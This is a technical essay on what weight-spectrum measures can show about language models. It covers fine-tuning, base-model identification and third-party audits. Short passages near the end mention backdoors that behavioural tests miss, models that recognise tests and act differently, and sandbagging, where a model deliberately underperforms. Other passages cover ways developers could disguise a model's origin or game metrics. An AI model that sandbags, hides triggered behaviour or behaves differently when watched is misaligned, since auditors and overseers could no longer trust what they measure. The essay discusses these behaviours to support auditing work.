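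On substitute data the gradient is usually not zero, which affects worst-case measures more than average-case ones. If the loss has slope 0.1 and curvature 2 in some direction, a step of 0.01 uphill adds 0.001 because of the slope and only 0.0001 because of the curvature. A worst-case measure then mostly reflects the slope. Average-case measures are safer because the slope's effects cancel over random uphill and downhill steps, while the curvature's effect remains.

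Model size is a further obstacle. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes the true Hessian spectrum as infeasible to compute for models with billions of parameters, and instead estimates sharpness from the effect of small changes to the weights. The estimate closely followed the largest Hessian eigenvalue throughout the pretraining of Pythia-14m, but that model has only 14 million parameters.

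## What singular vectors and spectra show about fine-tuning and origin

A layer's weight spectrum shows how strongly the layer amplifies different input directions, but the singular vectors are needed to identify those directions. Anyone with the weights can compute these vectors without data, and comparing them between a model and its fine-tuned version shows what fine-tuning changed.

### Where image classifiers store what they learn

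In the image classifiers Thamm and colleagues examined, only the singular vectors with the largest singular values looked non-random. In a random matrix, the components of a singular vector of length m follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, so one can test each vector separately against that distribution. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, applied this test to a network with three hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. In the first hidden layer, the vectors began to fail the test at singular values above 2.3, a range that includes about 14% of the vectors. A fitted Marchenko–Pastur law ended at about 2, so the two criteria put the boundary between noise and learned structure in nearly the same place.

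They then set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and measured accuracy. In a convolutional layer of MiniAlexNet, they could remove about 90% of the values before training accuracy dropped sharply. When the network had learned entirely random labels, accuracy dropped sharply after they removed about 30%. The rule that generalizes therefore needs only a few large singular values, while memorizing labels also uses values in the middle of the spectrum.

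Removing singular values from the middle of the spectrum can improve a network. With 40% of the training labels shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values raised test accuracy by up to 2.5%. Across all the experiments, the gain reached 6% when the largest values were also shrunk. Shrinking them corrects for noise, which pushes outliers upwards. In the earlier 4096 × 1024 example, a planted direction with a singular value of 64 appears in the spectrum at 101.

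Detecting memorization this way still requires data. The vectors that held the memorized labels passed the randomness test, and only the accuracy measurements showed their role. Staats and colleagues also needed labelled images to decide how many singular values to remove. Filtering no longer helped when they kept training networks long after reaching perfect training accuracy, which they attribute to noise and information mixing in the spectrum.

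A layer can also learn without any visible change in its spectrum. Thamm and colleagues trained a network by lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. Its second hidden layer kept an almost perfect Marchenko–Pastur spectrum and random-looking singular vectors, yet the network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training. Restoring that layer's initial weights lowered accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something. Thamm and colleagues suggest analysing the difference between the trained and initial weights instead, where they found a random bulk and a low-rank part that carried relevant information.

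### Small singular values in transformers

Some small singular values matter in transformers, although the removal experiments on image classifiers suggest that small values are dispensable. For *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow took each matrix in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and divided its singular values into ten equal groups by size. They then removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type. Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity considerably. In the two MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups in the middle.

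The lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law helps to explain this. In the 4096 × 1024 example, the law puts the smallest singular value of pure noise at a third of the largest. A much smaller value in a matrix of that shape suggests that training has suppressed a direction. In Pythia's MLP matrices, some values lay below the lower edge, and their vectors aligned with principal directions of the layer's inputs. A direction's contribution to the output is its singular value times the size of the input along it, so a direction with a singular value ten times smaller contributes twice as much if the input along it is 20 times larger.

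In one Pythia layer tracked through pretraining, the singular vectors with the largest singular values aligned with the inputs within 1,000 updates, while those with the smallest aligned only late in training. The exponent α describes the upper part of the spectrum, so it does not capture this late learning at the lower end.

Staats and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning relies on the small singular values. They found that removing the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions hardly changed its accuracy, while removing the smallest tenth afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. They warn that compressing a finished model could therefore undo its alignment training. But fine-tuning can compensate for values removed beforehand, which may explain the whole difference. The experiment also involved no alignment training, and the Pythia results show that small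 singular values can matter without any fine-tuning. The abstract of the published version of *Small Singular Values Matter* omits the warning about alignment and makes the narrower claim that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuning leaves in the weights

Developers often fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains only an added matrix of low rank r. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the directions that this adds:

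1. Compute the singular vectors of the matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the ten vectors with the largest singular values after fine-tuning.
3. For each one, find its highest cosine similarity with any singular vector of the original matrix.
4. If even this similarity is low, count the vector as an "intruder dimension".

An unchanged vector has a similarity of 1, while a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.06. The models fine-tuned with LoRA had intruder dimensions, which resemble none of the original singular vectors, among their leading vectors, but the fully fine-tuned models did not. For example, if the largest singular values of a matrix are 10, 6 and 5, and LoRA adds an unrelated direction with a singular value of 7, the new direction ranks second. Full fine-tuning can spread its changes over the whole matrix, and in these experiments it mostly made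 small adjustments to the existing leading directions.

Shuttleworth and colleagues link intruder dimensions to forgetting what the model learned in pretraining. As a diagnostic, intruder dimensions mainly indicate that the developer fine-tuned the model with LoRA. Their absence does not rule out LoRA, since LLaMA-2-7B had none after LoRA training on mathematics with r = 2048.

Someone who has the base model can also subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model. After LoRA, the difference has at most r non-zero singular values, apart from rounding errors. Subtraction also makes small changes easier to detect. In the 4096 × 1024 example, a planted direction with a singular value of 32 was undetectable because it fell below the threshold of about 45. Suppose that fine-tuning adds this direction along with random changes whose standard deviation is a twentieth of the original noise's.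 The threshold for the difference matrix is then only about 2.3, so the direction's singular value is far above it.

In 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan proposed identifying newly learned behaviour from the top singular vectors of the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' weights. A singular vector is only a list of numbers, so interpreting it requires finding which inputs activate it. The method also requires the base model, which developers do not always release or even name.

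Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measure how far fine-tuning rotates a model's leading singular directions. For each weight matrix, they compare the space spanned by the base model's 256 leading left singular vectors with the corresponding space in the fine-tuned model, using the cosines of the angles between the two. A cosine of 1 means a shared direction and 0 a perpendicular one. Their score, subspace alignment, averages the three smallest cosines in each matrix, then averages over the three lowest layers, and then over the types of matrix.

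| Model | Change | Subspace alignment with the original |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned on 5,200 examples | 0.976 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 0.889 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Official instruction tuning | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Official instruction tuning | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rounded to 8 bits per weight | 0.947 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rounded to 4 bits per weight | 0.357 |

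Chen and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the amount of fine-tuning data. But they made three passes through the data in every run, with batches of 128, so training on the larger data set took about 1,219 steps instead of 122. The score may reflect the number of steps as much as the number of examples.

Rounding Qwen2.5-7B's weights to four bits lowered the score far more than official instruction tuning did, even though rounding involves no training. The cut-off at 256 vectors may be partly responsible. If the 256th and 257th singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can swap their vectors, which drops one of the cosines to about zero. The results for the model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples fit this explanation, since its score rose from 0.889 to 0.979 when the average included the 20 smallest cosines instead of only the smallest three.

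The score is also a weak guide to the method of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Tulu 3, a post-trained version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, scored 0.783 after supervised fine-tuning and the same after further training on preference data, which mark one of two answers as better.

### Identifying the base model

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base requires knowing which model is the base. Zhang and colleagues try to identify it from α. They use the half-spectrum rule to compute α for the seven main weight matrices in every layer, which gives 224 values for a 32-layer model. For each type of matrix, they compute the rank correlation between the two models' values across layers, then average the seven correlations. The similarity depends only on the order of the values across layers, so adding 1 to every α would not change it.

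They tested this signature on 128 models derived from eight bases, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, by assigning each model to the base with the most similar signature. The method was right for all but two models (98.4% accuracy). The errors mostly involved closely related bases, such as two versions of Mistral-7B.

In this test, however, the correct answer was always among the eight candidates. With an unknown model, one also needs a threshold to recognize when none of the candidates is the base. The table compares LLaMA-2-7B with other models and with altered copies of itself. The last column gives the ordinary cosine similarity between the two sets of weights.

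| Compared with LLaMA-2-7B | Similarity of α signatures | Cosine similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Six fine-tuned versions | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| LLaMA-7B, trained separately | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B, trained separately | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Four other separately trained models | 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Copy with 30% of weights pruned | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Copy with 50% of weights pruned | 0.89 | 0.90 |
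| Copy with 70% of weights pruned | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Copy with noise as large as the weights | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Copy with reordered MLP units | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The separately trained LLaMA-7B scored higher in similarity to LLaMA-2-7B than the pruned copies of LLaMA-2-7B did. In another comparison, the merged model EvoLLM-JP scored between 0.80 and 0.87 with three models that appear to be its sources. No single threshold on α-signature similarity would classify all these cases correctly. Meta made both LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, so a similar training recipe may explain their high score. If so, high similarity can result from a shared recipe, not only from a shared base model.

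Zhang and colleagues describe Huawei's Pangu-Pro-MoE as derived from Qwen2.5-14B and report a similarity of 0.91. Huawei has denied basing the model on another company's. The score is much higher than the 0.30 for the older Qwen1.5-14B but slightly lower than the score for the two separately trained LLaMA models, so it does not settle the dispute.

Ordinary cosine similarity separated related from unrelated models in every row except the last, so it is the better choice for two models of the same shape if nobody has tried to disguise the connection. Cosine similarity fails if a developer reorders the hidden units. The α signature still works in that case, but a developer could disguise it by rescaling individual units.

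Chen and colleagues use a simpler quantity, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values. This is the Frobenius norm, which they call spectral energy, and shuffling the weights would not change it. Their Trace score is the correlation of these norms across layers, averaged over the types of matrix. All 20 pairs of models with a shared base scored at least 0.997, while pairs of different-sized models from the same series scored at most 0.930. This is a cleaner separation than any in the results for α, although the test did not include LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. A developer could also easily evade Trace by rescaling the value and output matrices by a different factor in each layer, which would change the pattern of norms.

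Trace is less reliable for deciding whether two models belong to the same series. Chen and colleagues report that a random same-series pair scores higher than a random independent pair 85% of the time. The scores in their appendix imply 96% for the original models and 84% for copies with a little added noise. That noise cut the score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from 0.62 to 0.03. The paper's "over 110" model pairs are 57 different pairs, each counted once without the noise and once with it.

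None of these scores has a known rate of false accusations. Formal independence tests, such as those in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), are meant to provide one. The simplest kind uses the fact that the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so if two models were trained independently, the first unit in one has no special relation to the first unit in the other. The test compares the weights of the two models, then reorders one model's units at random 999 times and repeats the comparison each time. If the original order gives the highest similarity of all 1,000, the p-value is 0.001. The α signature cannot be the similarity measure in this test because reordering the units does not change it.

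A developer can evade this test by reordering a copied model's units, so a tester would first have to match the units, for instance by their activations. Zhang and colleagues report that α can help match whole layers. When they aligned LLaMA-3.1-8B with the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B, the best match skipped four of the larger model's 32 layers, which is consistent with earlier matching based on activations.

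### Predicting benchmark scores from relatives

Zhang and colleagues also used the signatures to predict benchmark scores for 499 language models. For each prediction, they averaged the known scores of the three models with the most similar signatures, giving closer models more weight. Over 100 random splits into 249 reference models and 250 test models, the mean error on MMLU was 1.95 points, on scores that ranged from 23 to about 71. A competing method that has to run each model on a set of prompts had an MMLU error of 3.14 points but did better on two of the three other benchmarks.

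Random splits make this task much easier, because relatives of a test model are likely to be in the reference set. Suppose the reference set contains 15 fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B with MMLU scores between 44 and 48. The signature of another version will match some of these most closely, and the prediction will usually be within a point or two. The signature only has to identify the base model for this to work, and need not contain any information about quality. Zhang and colleagues don't report results on held-out model families or a comparison with predictions based only on the base model's name, either of which would be a fairer test.

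They do report a test within two families, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, using fine-tuned models that had gained more than five points over their base. The predicted and actual rankings were significantly correlated in seven of eight cases. The exception was MMLU in the LLaMA-2-13B family, where the p-value appears to be 0.83. (The table labels its numbers as correlations, but they fit the text only if they are p-values.) The signature therefore retains some trace of fine-tuning, but it is unclear how much, because p-values don't give the strength of a correlation. Models based on CodeLlama also formed their own group among the descendants of LLaMA-2-7B, so a model's nearest neighbours may share its fine-tuned ancestor as well as its original base.

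Post-training usually changes the signature very little, so it can identify a model's base. In the example Zhang and colleagues plot, LLaMA-3.1 and its post-trained version Tulu 3 both have an α of about 2.85. In a model they followed through pretraining, the pattern over depth had settled by step 16,000 and hardly changed afterward. The similarity was still 0.97 after they added noise as large as the weights, which would ruin most language models. The noise raised α in most layers but largely preserved the layers' ranking by α.

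A measure this stable is of little use for finding out what post-training did. If one developer fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B to refuse dangerous requests and another fine-tuned it to answer them, both versions would probably have a similarity of about 0.99 with the base. The signature could help an outsider identify which base model's weights to subtract, but to find the difference in behaviour, they would have to examine the directions of the weight change or test the models.

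## Using weight spectra in a third-party audit

Outside auditors check a developer's models or practices on behalf of customers, the public or a government. They can use weight spectra only if they have access to the model's weights, which they do not always get. They also need the weights to examine how fine-tuning changed a model, but they can test its behaviour just by querying it.

### What each level of access allows

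*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies the usual names for levels of access, which come from software testing, to AI. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about development, such as the training data, the code and the developer's own test results. As far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation.

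| What the auditor has | Spectral measures | What the same access allows without spectra |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | None of those described so far | Benchmarks and attempts to provoke harmful outputs |
| Weights | α, norms, stable rank, traps, singular vectors | Fine-tuning, interpretability, attacks that use gradients |
| Weights and substitute text | Also K-FAC and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues | Error on new text |
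| Weights and training data | Also sharpness at the training minimum | The generalization gap itself, and searches for memorized passages |
| Training records and earlier checkpoints | Also α and traps over time, with the optimizer known | The developer's record of held-out error |

Weight spectra are most useful to an auditor who has the weights but not the training data or records. Users of open-weight models are in this position, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data. An auditor who has the data can measure the generalization gap directly and has little reason to estimate it from α.

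Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any calculation on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Spectra suit this arrangement because little data has to leave the developer's servers. The 224 main matrices of LLaMA-2-7B contain about 6.5 billion weights but have about 917,000 eigenvalues. Nobody could rebuild the model from the eigenvalues alone, because that would also require the singular vectors.

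### What laws and proposed standards require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (July 2026) requires annual independent audits from 2028. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the broadly similar laws of California and New York have no such audit requirement.

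The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act, which includes writing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but can require the auditor to review them on site and forbid copying. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Act lists three ways this could happen: a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight, or escapes control.

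α was designed to measure how well a network was trained, which is a different matter. A well-trained model may be more dangerous in the Act's sense than a poorly trained one because it is more capable. The audits will also miss most of the models on which researchers have tested spectral metrics. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold.

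In the European Union, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so (European Commission, *Article 92*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the access that developers may have to give, which can include the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the access their own employees have. This would be enough to compute any weight spectrum. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must also report on external evaluations before releasing a model (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

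*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for an audit standard. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates that it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access to the model | Duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, with samples of logs and training data | Months | $1 million or more |
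| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, with training data | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | The same, with tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Full white-box access comes only at AAL-3, which they did not consider feasible in January 2026. An auditor who followed the near-term recommendations might therefore never compute a complete set of weight spectra.

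No weight-spectrum metric appears in the Illinois audit clause, the Commission's rules on access, or the assurance levels and access types that Brundage and colleagues propose. The closest task is at AAL-2, where auditors would develop "statistical model signatures" to confirm that the audited model is the one the developer deployed. The α signature would be a poor choice for this because fine-tuning hardly changes it.

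### The case for spectral metrics

An auditor can compute a spectral metric for any open checkpoint without proprietary data, often within minutes. Zhang and colleagues computed the α signature of LLaMA-2-7B in 337 seconds on one GPU, not counting the time to load the model. Two competing methods, which must run the model on prompts or data samples, took 2,633 and 5,393 seconds. The calculation costs a negligible amount compared with the cheapest audit in the table above.

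A weight spectrum also involves no test questions, so it avoids two problems with benchmarks: the developer may have trained the model on the questions, and the model may recognize the test and behave differently during it.

Prakash and Martin suggest that developers could treat a rising number of correlation traps as a warning during training, and that users could use traps to find layers whose behaviour they should test before fine-tuning. Both uses are reasonable because further tests would follow. Their suggestion that regulators could use traps to gauge a model's safety goes beyond their evidence, because their experiments measured accuracy on digits, sums and artificial facts, not safety. They also use a random-input test to separate harmful traps from benign ones, but they say its scale depends on the model. A regulator therefore could not use it to compare two developers' models.

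### A proposed audit rule for crash classifiers

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that a third party could audit a model with only its weights. They recommend flagging any model whose α is below 2 or whose spectrum has collapsed so far that no power law fits. They compared nine kinds of model, from the language model BERT to decision trees, trained on Iowa crash records for tasks such as deciding whether a crash happened at an intersection. They also made deliberately overfit versions of all but one kind.

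On the reported averages for the intersection task, this rule flags seven of the eight overfit models and none of the nine sound ones. It also detects overfitting that barely changes ordinary scores. Overfitting lowered BERT's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.874 to 0.862, but it lowered the model's agreement with human experts from 0.68 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

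However, little of this evidence concerns weights, because only the three language models have weight matrices that the method can use directly. For most of the others, Shihab and colleagues build a substitute matrix from the data. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, this means retraining the model five times. Only two of the three language models had an overfit version. The rule caught one but missed the other, ALBERT, whose average α was 2.08.

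The results also conflict with one another. In the BERT run that the paper plots, α fell below 2 at epoch 5, but validation loss kept improving until epoch 7, so the rule would have flagged the model when its validation loss was lowest. Yet the BERT models whose training was stopped based on validation loss had a reported average α of 2.87. For logistic regression, Shihab and colleagues predict that overfitting sends α towards infinity, but they measured 1.68.

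The main rank correlation that Shihab and colleagues report, between α and agreement with experts across 15 models, is 0.89, but the averages in their table give 0.64. Among the nine sound models the correlation is only 0.10, so α mostly separates the sound models from the overfit ones. They also report that a score combining F1, α and traps ranks the sound models better than F1 alone, with Kendall correlations of 0.79 for the combined score and 0.50 for F1. Applying their formula to the published averages gives 0.33 for the combined score and 0.44 for F1.

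### An audit of an open-weight model

Suppose an auditor has downloaded a language model with 7 billion parameters and 224 main weight matrices. The developer has not released any training data or named a base model. The table shows what spectra can contribute to answering six questions about the model.

| Question | Spectral measure | Strongest evidence | Known failures | Test that must confirm it |
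|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which base model does it come from? | Order of α across layers, compared with candidate bases | Zhang and colleagues matched 126 of 128 models to the right base out of eight | Gives 0.92 for two separately trained LLaMA models | Comparison of weights and activations, or a formal independence test |
| Are any layers undertrained? | α of each matrix, compared with the same matrix in a similar model | Training lowered α from about 9 to about 4 in small digit networks | Matrix shape, optimizer and fitting rule also affect α, and some good models work with an untrained layer | Retrain the layer and measure error on new text |
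| Is it overfitted? | α below 2, and correlation traps | Traps appeared as test accuracy fell in three long training runs | Traps missed early memorization, and α flagged a network at its best | New test questions, written after the model's release |
| Has it memorized private or copyrighted text? | K-FAC decomposition, using substitute text | Removing low-curvature terms cut exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% | Does not measure how much the model memorized, and nobody has tested it with substitute text | Give the model the beginnings of suspected passages |
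| Did compression damage it? | Change in α signature from the uncompressed model | Similarity fell to 0.40 when 70% of weights were pruned | Gives 0.89 for both 30% and 50% pruning | The same benchmarks on both versions |
| Is it harmful or deceptive? | None with evidence behind it; the leading directions of the change from the base model may show where to look | Fine-tuning can add directions that stand out in the weight difference | A direction has no meaning until someone finds what activates it | Behavioural tests, fine-tuning and interpretability |

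The auditor should start by identifying the model's origin, because the other measurements can then be compared with those of a known base model. Combining methods helps identify it. Zhang and colleagues report that comparing activations on 300 prompts gave a similarity of only 0.15 for the two separately trained LLaMA models, correctly separating them. But it also gave 0.14 for one fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2-7B, which the α signature correctly matched at 0.99. An auditor limited to queries would have done worse, because comparing the models' outputs gave 0.99 for the separately trained pair and 0.03 for a Chinese-language version of LLaMA-2-7B.

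The overfitting check will probably flag many matrices. At the rates in the 2021 survey, 22 to 45 of this model's matrices would have an α below 2. The auditor cannot retrain all of them, but new test questions would show whether the model as a whole has a problem. If it does, the flags may help locate it.

For detecting compression, α has an advantage over a crude comparison of outputs, which still gave a similarity of 0.99 after 70% of the weights were removed. But an auditor who has both the original and compressed versions can benchmark each one. If the developer released only the compressed version, the auditor has no original signature to compare it with.

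### What an audit metric needs

An auditor has to fix the threshold before seeing the model, because otherwise the choice can decide the result. Even the normal range for α is unsettled. WeightWatcher's usual range is 2 to 6, while Shihab and colleagues use 2 to 4 and say that it may need adjusting for each field. A layer with an α of 5 is therefore normal only by WeightWatcher's standard. A usable standard would have to specify the fitting rule, the matrix shapes, the optimizer and how to combine the layers.

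The threshold also needs a known false-alarm rate, which is hard to establish with only a few models. The rule for crash classifiers flagged none of nine sound models, but a rule that wrongly flags 28% of sound models would also flag none of nine one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a developer of the metric would need to test at least 59 sound models and get no false alarms. These models would have to resemble the ones auditors will examine. The developer would also need a similar collection of faulty models to estimate how many faults the metric misses.

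False alarms are more likely in large models because they have more matrices to test. If a test wrongly flags 1% of sound matrices, and its errors are independent, 89% of sound models with 224 matrices will have at least one flag. Keeping false alarms to 5% of sound models would require an error rate of about 1 in 4,400 per matrix. Nobody has measured error rates anywhere near that precisely for α or for traps.

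The evidence for traps also has little independent replication, since it comes mainly from one pair of researchers. Shihab and colleagues count "correlation traps" too, but they omit the shuffle and count eigenvalues far beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge in the trained matrix itself. Strong learned structure can also produce such eigenvalues, so their counts do not replicate the earlier result.

Mason-Williams and colleagues propose a minimum test for new data-free metrics. To pass, a metric must reflect the difference in performance between restoring a layer's initial weights and giving it new random ones. Only a metric that takes into account how the layers fit together could pass. Until one does, they recommend measures that use data.

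Last, the metric must remain reliable when the developer has a reason to alter the weights. Some changes to a network's weights leave its outputs the same but change its α, so a good value does not prove good training if the developer knew which metric the auditor would use. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should protect their criteria against gaming. The European rules help by letting the Commission make a developer switch off any logging of the Commission's access, which would hide the evaluators' calculations. However, secrecy is a weak defence for a published metric. A better defence is to use metrics that are unaffected by weight changes that preserve the outputs, and to accept a favourable result only when tests of the model's behaviour agree with it.

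### Behavioural tests and interpretability

Behavioural tests have the advantage of measuring what the auditor wants to know. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence of how the system would behave in practice, whatever its architecture. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a conclusion that an AAL-1 audit could support: in a three-week evaluation, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion is limited, but a customer or regulator can act on it. A comparable conclusion from weight spectra would be that no layer had an α below 2, but no study has established what that implies about cyberattacks or any other harm.

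Casper and colleagues stress that behavioural tests can miss a great deal. There are too many possible inputs to test, and ordinary test sets do not reliably find backdoors, harmful behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Weight spectra can be computed without choosing any inputs, but there is no good evidence that they reveal backdoors.

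An auditor with the weights has better ways than spectra to find what queries miss. The auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing them. Fine-tuning can reveal dangerous abilities that a model has but does not normally show. Interpretability methods examine what the activations and weights represent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 to use a model's internals to investigate sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. A spectrum could not detect sandbagging, because α describes the strength of a layer's directions, not when the model uses them.

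Singular vectors can be a starting point for interpretability work. If the auditor finds the base model, they can remove each leading direction of the weight difference in turn and check whether the behaviour changes. For the model in the table, the spectral part would take minutes, and the auditor would spend most of their time finding the inputs that activate each direction and testing the effects of removing it.
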